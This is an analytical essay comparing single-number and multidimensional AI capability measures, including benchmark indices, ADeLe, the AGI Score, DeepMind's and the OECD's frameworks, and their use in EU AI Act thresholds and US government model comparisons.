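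Even within software, a model's time horizon doesn't show how much its results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether it can do any particular two-hour task.

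METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

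### Would an index have warned of a jump in hacking ability?

For a regulator, the most serious thing a general score could hide is a sudden rise in one dangerous ability. We can roughly check for this using results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberate weak point. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

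The table compares this change with others between the same two models.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3 September | 61 | 61 |
| CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs that succeeded | None | All 11 |

The Epoch figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A 4-point rise, equivalent to less than one doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch launched the index, would not have looked alarming. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no difference between the two models' overall scores. By the end of September, the scores in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) implied a 6-point lead for GPT-6 Astra. A revision of the index may explain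 the change.

The Zero Energy result probably exaggerates the growth in hacking ability, because an attack on a network succeeds only if every step in a long series succeeds. A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 30 steps will complete the attack about 4% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it will complete the attack about 74% of the time. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show what the public could do with them.

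On CyScenarioBench, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%, a smaller rise but still a bigger one than the index would have predicted. A 4-point gain on Epoch's index multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 on WeirdML and 2.3 on ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with very different slopes. Those multipliers would have raised the CyScenarioBench success rate to somewhere between 34% and 46%. Hacking tests may have steeper slopes, but nobody could learn that from the index alone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the source of the CyScenarioBench figures, also reports gains of different sizes on other hacking tests, and neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

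The next release shows the opposite mismatch. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but its success rate on Zero Energy could not rise, because GPT-6 Astra already took over the network every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On this network, only time and cost can show how much more capable the newer model is.

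Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that, based on preliminary tests of the model's hacking ability, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems without human help.

But separate scores for older models would not have predicted the jump either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, with no sign that the next model would succeed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A separate hacking score helps evaluators judge a new model only if someone has tested that model.

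The general index did rank the two models in the right order. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a higher general score is a good reason to test a model for hacking, even if it is a poor estimate of the result. Models from other companies would be a better check. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scores 164 on Epoch's index, between the two OpenAI models, but is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's separate software score. AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for it.

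### Do the gaps close by themselves?

Defenders of a single score can reply that weak areas soon catch up, and that a general score predicts performance in most of them because benchmark results tend to rise together. Plenty of evidence supports this. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on an earlier, weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models had beaten AISI's hardest network. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, consistency on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam rose from 31% to 62%.

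Abstract puzzles may be the best example. In late August, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecast that AI models would reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. Days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the same series as the puzzles that define that dimension. The forecast may have been too cautious, though a near-perfect score on one benchmark does not prove that a model has reached expert level in fluid intelligence as a whole. GPT-6 Astra was still consistently right on only 83% of the groups in Humanity's First Exam.

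The reply is fairly convincing for long-term forecasts. The general trend can say a lot about whether AI models will be good at using computers in three years. It is much less helpful for choosing a model already on sale, because a hospital that needs software to read charts this year gains nothing from an improvement next year. A general index is also less useful as a warning when models catch up quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness against a well-defended network disappeared within one generation of models, while one index rose by 4 points and another did not change at first.

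## How do evaluations with several dimensions work, and do they predict better?

A *capability profile* scores a model separately on different abilities, so it can show weaknesses that a single index hides. But a profile with badly chosen categories could be very detailed and still be a poor predictor of how the model will do on a new task.

Four recent schemes take quite different approaches. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates how demanding each test question is in 18 respects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, and scores progress towards it. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, set out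 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), compares AI systems with a sample of people. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has experts rate AI on its AI Capability Indicators.

| Scheme | Dimensions | Source of the scores | One overall number? | Systems scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 18 | Results on questions with known demands | No | 15 language models |
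| AGI Score | 10 | Graders' judgements on a list of tasks | Yes | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's framework | 10 | Comparison with a sample of people | No | Three imaginary systems |
| OECD indicators | 9 | Experts' ratings | Not in the indicators themselves | The state of the art in November 2024 |

### Rating the questions before the models

Zhou and colleagues start by rating the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, or marking guides, one for each thing that can make a question demanding. Each rubric describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions for each level.

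| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does not know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences, such as mathematics; applied sciences, such as medicine |
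| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, or how unusual the question is; volume, or how long it would take a competent person |

A nineteenth rating records how hard the right answer is to guess. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers checked these by rating samples of the questions themselves and discussing any large disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently, then, though a check by outsiders would be more convincing.

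The meaning of the levels is less clear. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to solve a question at level 3, and one in 1,000 a question at level 4. Zhou and colleagues leave proper calibration to future work, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. They suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, yet most children can pass it by about the age of five. It is therefore doubtful that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, as the researchers intend, or that it means the same thing for every demand.

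After a model answers the questions, Zhou and colleagues calculate its success rate at each level of each demand. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, because other difficulties could distort the result. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates for each demand. The model's ability on that demand is the level at which the curve predicts 50% success.

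An earlier version of the study, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas adding models to the Epoch Capabilities Index can change every model's score.

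Estimates of ability above 5 are much less certain. The battery contains very few questions that hard, so these estimates depend on the shape of the curve and on an artificial data point that sets the success rate at level 20 to zero. This point has as much weight as all the real results together.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile, which anyone can compare with a benchmark's demands. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems typically require levels 2 and 1 respectively. It scored 13.3% on a hard set of olympiad problems, with some demands at 4 or 5. It also did slightly worse on GPQA, the set of expert-level science questions, than on an easier set of olympiad problems. The profile explains this result, because GPQA requires less reasoning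 but much more knowledge.

The ratings can also be used to check construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions' demands for that ability average at least level 2 and cover a wide range of levels. None of the 20 benchmarks measured what was intended and nothing else. A set of civil service exam questions, for instance, is meant to test logical reasoning, but by these criteria it measures only knowledge of the applied and social sciences.

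### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues use a random forest, a method that averages the forecasts of many decision trees, to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They train a separate forest for each model on its past successes and failures. The forest takes a question's 19 ratings and returns a probability of success.

The researchers measure the accuracy of the forecasts with AUROC. If we randomly pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the forest gave the first question a higher probability of being answered correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1.

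On new questions from familiar tasks, ADeLe's forest averaged 0.84, as did a Llama model that the researchers had trained to forecast success from a question's text. When the researchers held back whole tasks during training, ADeLe's forest reached 0.81, the Llama model 0.79, and a second forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words 0.74. When they held back whole benchmarks, ADeLe's forest fell to 0.75, and the other two methods dropped considerably more.

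On new tasks, the forest led the Llama model by only 0.02, but its probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates. They differed by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the Llama model. Once the questions have ratings, the forest also trains in seconds on a laptop, whereas training the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

These results support the ratings more directly than the profile. The forest learns from thousands of individual results how the model's success varies with the 19 ratings, and it never uses the model's 18 abilities. A buyer or regulator who has only the chart of abilities could compare it with the demands of a task, but the published accuracy doesn't apply to predictions made that way. The earlier version of the study recommends a trained predictor such as the forest instead.

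The models are also old. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales need harder questions. On new benchmarks, the AUROC of the forecasts fell more for reasoning models (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for other models (by 0.01 to 0.06). Most leading models now reason at length before answering, so the lower figures better indicate how well ADeLe could predict performance today.

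### From ten abilities back to one number

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to the total score, and a score of 100 represents AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
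| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days or weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
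| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues base these scores on a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed benchmark. Anyone can judge whether a system can do the tasks, so different graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 the Hendrycks project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

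*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 assessment of AGI definitions, points out that fixing the list in advance stops a developer from passing by choosing the areas in which its system excels. But a system could cover all ten areas and still be unable to cope with new conditions, which the definition does not require.

The total uses compensatory scoring, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that it can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would give it a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

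Fourati (2025) proposes a stricter total in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. It uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest abilities. For a system with two abilities, scored 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50. The result falls to 30 as *p* approaches 0 and to 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It reduces GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% figure comes from an earlier version of the definition.

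A stricter average can still depend on arbitrary choices. A score of zero would make M(p) zero whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score to about 36%, although no grader could reliably tell a memory score of 0% from one of 1%. The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would add 3 points to the ordinary average but more than double Fourati's score, to about 55%.

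GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and Fourati points out that 24% is closer to those results than 58% is. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit. The right penalty for a weakness depends on what the system is used for. An assistant that translates single documents hardly needs long-term memory, but one that manages a patient's care for a year would be dangerous without it.

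### Comparing machines with people

Burnell, who also led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores, and colleagues at DeepMind propose a framework of ten faculties with no overall score. One of the colleagues, Shane Legg, had earlier helped devise the universal intelligence formula, which reduces every agent to a single number. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

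Evaluators would give a system a range of private tasks for each of ten faculties, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. A system above the middle of the human range in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One below the middle in any faculty would probably struggle in some.

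Evaluators still have to decide how to weight the tasks when combining them within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave open whether to add up the results or use item response theory. On easy tasks, the percentage of people a system outperforms can also be low even when its score is perfect. If 80% of people answer every question correctly, a system with a perfect score outperforms only 20% of people.

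DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real system yet. Burnell and colleagues judged the existing tests inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore announced a public competition to build better ones. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, reports that each competitor chose either one of those four faculties or a fifth, executive functions.

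The OECD uses expert judgement to compare AI with people on nine scales. Two of them, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, concern physical action. The other seven are language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory.

Each scale has five levels, with a short description of what AI systems at each level can do accurately and consistently. The top level represents full human equivalence. More than 50 outside experts helped develop the indicators, which the OECD describes as a beta version.

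The OECD says its current ratings date from November 2024, so they predate GPT-5. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's summary of the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, AI is strongest in language, vision and data analysis, and weak in social intelligence, creativity and independent physical action.

Accounts of how the experts chose the levels differ slightly. The summary describes a combination of expert judgement and performance data. The ADeLe Team, which has an interest in promoting its own method, objects that experts assign the levels rather than deriving them from experimental results. Both may be accurate, because experts can study benchmark results before choosing a level even if they don't use a formula to convert results into levels. Without such a formula, though, an outsider can't easily check a rating or update it when a new model appears.

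The OECD has also begun to use the ratings in indexes. An OECD paper (2026) compares them with the requirements of different occupations and, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index". Keeping the dimensions separate still matters here because the paper finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision.

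The AGI Score, DeepMind's percentages and the OECD's levels all have a ceiling at or near human level. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics on the AGI Score, so a later model that is much better at mathematics cannot score higher. DeepMind's method would give the same score to any two systems that outperform everyone in the sample. A ceiling is acceptable for finding out whether AI has caught up with people, but a regulator worried about hacking also needs to know how far a system can surpass them. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, as long as somebody writes harder questions.

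### Do human categories fit machines?

All four schemes borrow at least some categories from research on people. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory roughly match the subfields of AI. It also noted that a tester who switches from testing tasks to testing abilities no longer has a clear definition of what to test.

One reason for doubt is that psychologists derived these abilities from differences between people, and AI models may not differ from one another in the same ways. Ilić and Gignac, for example, could not fit language models' scores to four of these abilities. GPT-5's profile also combines full marks in mathematics with no capacity to form lasting memories, which would be extraordinary in a person, though a brain injury might cause it.

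The schemes differ in which human abilities they use. Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory abilities out of a longer list, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, whereas the OECD includes object handling and robotics. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it without counting it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The 2025 version of the ADeLe study treats processing speed and working memory, which together make up 20% of the AGI Score, as uninformative about AI.

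A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person, even when the category seems to apply. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, on tasks such as putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. GPT-5 could handle much longer documents, but this improvement appeared only in its reading score because the memory tasks were sized for humans and too small to show it. Conversely, GPT-4 got no marks for a simple spelling ability that any literate adult has, partly because language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

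Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human thinking may be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems probably have abilities people lack. They present their list as a practical starting point, and it covers what a system can achieve, regardless of how it works internally. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to measure how close AI is to matching people, but weaker if the aim is to discover everything that matters about a machine, because a list of human abilities omits any that people lack.

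ADeLe has a better defence because its categories describe what questions require. A chemistry question requires knowledge of chemistry whoever answers it, so ADeLe does not need to assume that people and AI systems share the same structure of abilities. Zhou and colleagues treat two demands as distinct if many tasks could require a high level of one but not the other, even if every model that is good at one is also good at the other. ADeLe's 18 dimensions are therefore compatible with the finding that one factor accounts for most of the differences between models.

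The ADeLe Team adds that factor analysis can miss abilities that matter. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it explains none of the differences between them and will not appear as a factor. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so that ability does not distinguish them, but its absence matters a great deal to anyone who wants an assistant to remember last week's conversation.

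### Which schemes can predict?

Useful categories should help predict results on tasks nobody has tried yet. Only ADeLe has a published test of this, and its main comparisons do not show whether several dimensions predict better than one, because the other methods worked from the text of the questions. Zhou and colleagues also considered average accuracy, a single score, but it could only do as well as guessing because it assigns the same probability to every question. A fairer comparison would be with a method that combines a model's overall ability with one difficulty rating for each question, much as the Epoch index does for whole benchmarks.

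Such a rival might do fairly well. The 2025 version of the ADeLe study reports that the six most informative ratings predict success about as well as the full set. The 2026 version, however, states that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. The ADeLe Team describes volume, the time a task would take a person, as very predictive. Volume closely resembles the single scale behind METR's time horizons. The team maintains that adding the other dimensions improves substantially on using any one alone.

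Zhu and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab directly compared one dimension with several. Several dimensions predicted better in both studies, though in Zhu's only with linear methods. Both groups derived their dimensions from AI test results and named them afterwards, so the case for several dimensions does not depend on human categories. But these studies predicted overall benchmark scores, while ADeLe has the advantage of being able to forecast performance on a single new question.

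So far, the AGI Score, DeepMind's framework and the OECD indicators only describe AI capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but testing this requires profiles of real systems. Still, a law firm that sees a zero for long-term memory storage will know to ask how an assistant keeps track of a case that lasts for months. But a good profile would not show that the assistant could do the firm's work, and Burnell and colleagues consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the tasks people will use it for.

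## Where do laws and government testing rely on a single scale?

Legislators can't test a model on the work it will do, as a buyer can, because they have to write rules for models that nobody has built yet. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead relies largely on one number. It presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category for general-purpose models if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need less than two weeks to do that many.

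A legal trigger of this kind, called a *compute threshold*, relies on a single scale indirectly. It treats more computation as a sign of more capability, and more capability as a sign of more danger.

### Generality and "high-impact capabilities"

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its preamble says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as one. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines with a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. In practice, the test for generality depends mostly on size rather than breadth, though a model that only transcribes speech would fall outside the category however much computation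 it took to train.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* have extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. *Article 51* puts a model in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This definition assumes that models can be ranked. If one model leads in mathematics and another in hacking, someone has to decide which capabilities count before judging whether a third model matches the most advanced ones.

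The 10^25 threshold settles most cases, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. The others include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The list doesn't weight the criteria, so officials would look at something like a profile of the model and then make a yes-or-no decision.

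The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* describes training computation as only one of the relevant approximations of capability. It states that the computation threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks, and that these measures "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". A score could meet only part of this standard if it predicted results on other exams very well but predicted systemic risk poorly.

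The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of these replaces computation with another measure.

### A threshold based on benchmarks

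In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published two studies by outside experts on how to measure the Act's categories directly. Neither represents the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a single score based on general benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

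1. Test a wide range of models, from weak to strong, on several benchmarks.
2. Rescale the results so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.
3. Calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum on which the models differ most, and use it as the score.
4. Choose a reference model. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

They illustrated this with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects), GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

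score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The scoring is compensatory, so a gain of 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond makes up for a loss of about 14 points on MATH or 17 on HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference model, which put the threshold at 0.99.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
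|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |

The benchmark score and the compute threshold give conflicting results for two of these models. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, but it falls well below the benchmark threshold. Qwen2.5-72B meets the benchmark threshold, but its published size and training data imply about 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold. A different reference model would change these results, but Qwen2.5-72B would still score higher than Llama 3.1 405B. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that benchmarks can reflect factors that the amount of computation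 doesn't, such as the quality of the training data.

The first component accounted for 69% of the variance, and the four benchmarks had almost equal weights, between 23% and 26% each. As the study acknowledges, a simple average would do nearly as well. It would also be easier to explain. The weights reflect only how well each benchmark separates these models, so they are not evidence that the four matter equally for public safety.

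Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by dropping benchmarks. Dropping any one reversed the order of about 4% of model pairs, and dropping two reversed between 6% and 10%. They consider this robust enough for practical purposes. But most pairs are easy to order because the 33 models range from very weak to very strong, and a legal threshold matters most for models close to it. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05, and four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would have put it over.

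The data also contain errors, and the study calls itself a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. A small Llama 2 model from 2023 got 73% on MATH, the same as OpenAI's o1-preview and far more than GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. A regulator would need much cleaner results before basing duties on them.

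Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the most expensive benchmarks, on software engineering and machine learning, would come last. Strength in one area would not offset weakness in another, so a model that programs very well but has patchy general knowledge could be exempted from further testing at the first stage.

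Developers might also deliberately score low to avoid regulation. The study proposes banning them from training on the test questions and letting the regulator's own results override theirs. According to the study, low published scores should also discourage this by putting off customers.

The benchmarks and the threshold would be updated every six months because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Some models would leave the category as better ones appeared. That follows the legal definition, but a model that could help someone attack a power station could still do so after a stronger model came out.

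### Four abilities combined into one

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the Act's broader category: whether a model is general-purpose at all. They object to averaging benchmark scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. They start with 14 abilities, based partly on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and keep the four they consider most relevant:

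- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Evaluators would first exclude any model that cannot take instructions for a variety of tasks. They would then test the rest with ADeLe, which rates how demanding each question is, to find the level of demand at which each model succeeds half the time. After adjusting the levels to match human performance, they would combine the results into one measure of generality or count how many abilities reach a pass mark.

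The combined measure could be an ordinary average or one that penalises weaknesses more. Burden and colleagues tried three kinds of average on 15 language models, without the adjustment for human performance. The choice of average made very little difference, and the level of the threshold mattered much more. Under all three averages, eight models qualify at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5.

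The averages agree because the models have fairly even abilities in these four areas. They might not agree if more areas were included. Fourati's stricter average cut GPT-5's score by more than half, mainly because the model scored zero for long-term memory. Burden and colleagues left memory out of their final four areas, along with planning, social interaction and metacognition. That selection may partly explain why the choice of formula had little effect.

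They say a threshold of 4.0 fits what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90, just below the threshold, while a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 qualifies with 4.13. Llama 3.1 405B gets 3.73, so it would not count as general-purpose, even though its training computation puts it in the stricter category of models with systemic risk.

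Comparing the levels with people would be difficult too. Burden and colleagues intend level 3 to mean that about one person in 1,000 can solve a task, and level 5 that about one in 100,000 can. Confirming level 5 would take roughly 100,000 test-takers, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating. If the scale worked as intended, a threshold of 4.0 would mean tasks that one person in 10,000 can do, an oddly high standard for "competently".

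When they counted passes instead, requiring one more or one fewer ability changed the status of several models. They suggest that requiring three passes out of four might be reasonable, because even the best models have some weak spots.

Hobbhahn and colleagues derive their weights from differences between existing models, while Burden and colleagues choose abilities on theoretical grounds and measure each one separately, which would at least show why a model had failed. Both studies leave the threshold to the regulator, and they end in a single verdict because the law requires one. Neither tests whether its measure predicts systemic risk, the last of the three things called for in Recital 111.

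### Separate risks in the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the category of systemic risk, the EU's approach has several dimensions. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in every such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
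- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks that a particular model might pose. For each risk, they define levels based on measurable capabilities and decide in advance which level would be unacceptable, so a low score for manipulation cannot make up for a high score for weapons.

The code also lets developers compare models without weighting and combining their benchmark scores. A developer can treat a model as similarly safe to an older one for a particular risk if, among other conditions, the newer model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark. As with the baseball players, this method leaves some pairs of models unranked.

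The single number therefore determines which models must undergo the separate assessments that decide how they are treated. An error in applying this filter matters most when it misses a dangerous model, because nobody is then required to assess it. The obvious example is a specialised model trained with modest computation. The main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

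### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

Government testing in the United States uses an overall score for a different purpose. According to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition in AI. Judging who is ahead lends itself to a single scale, and CAISI used one in May 2026 when it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

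The estimate came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, with equal slopes, so a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving any task by 10. The table shows the nine benchmarks CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with results for two American models.

| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
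| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
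| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

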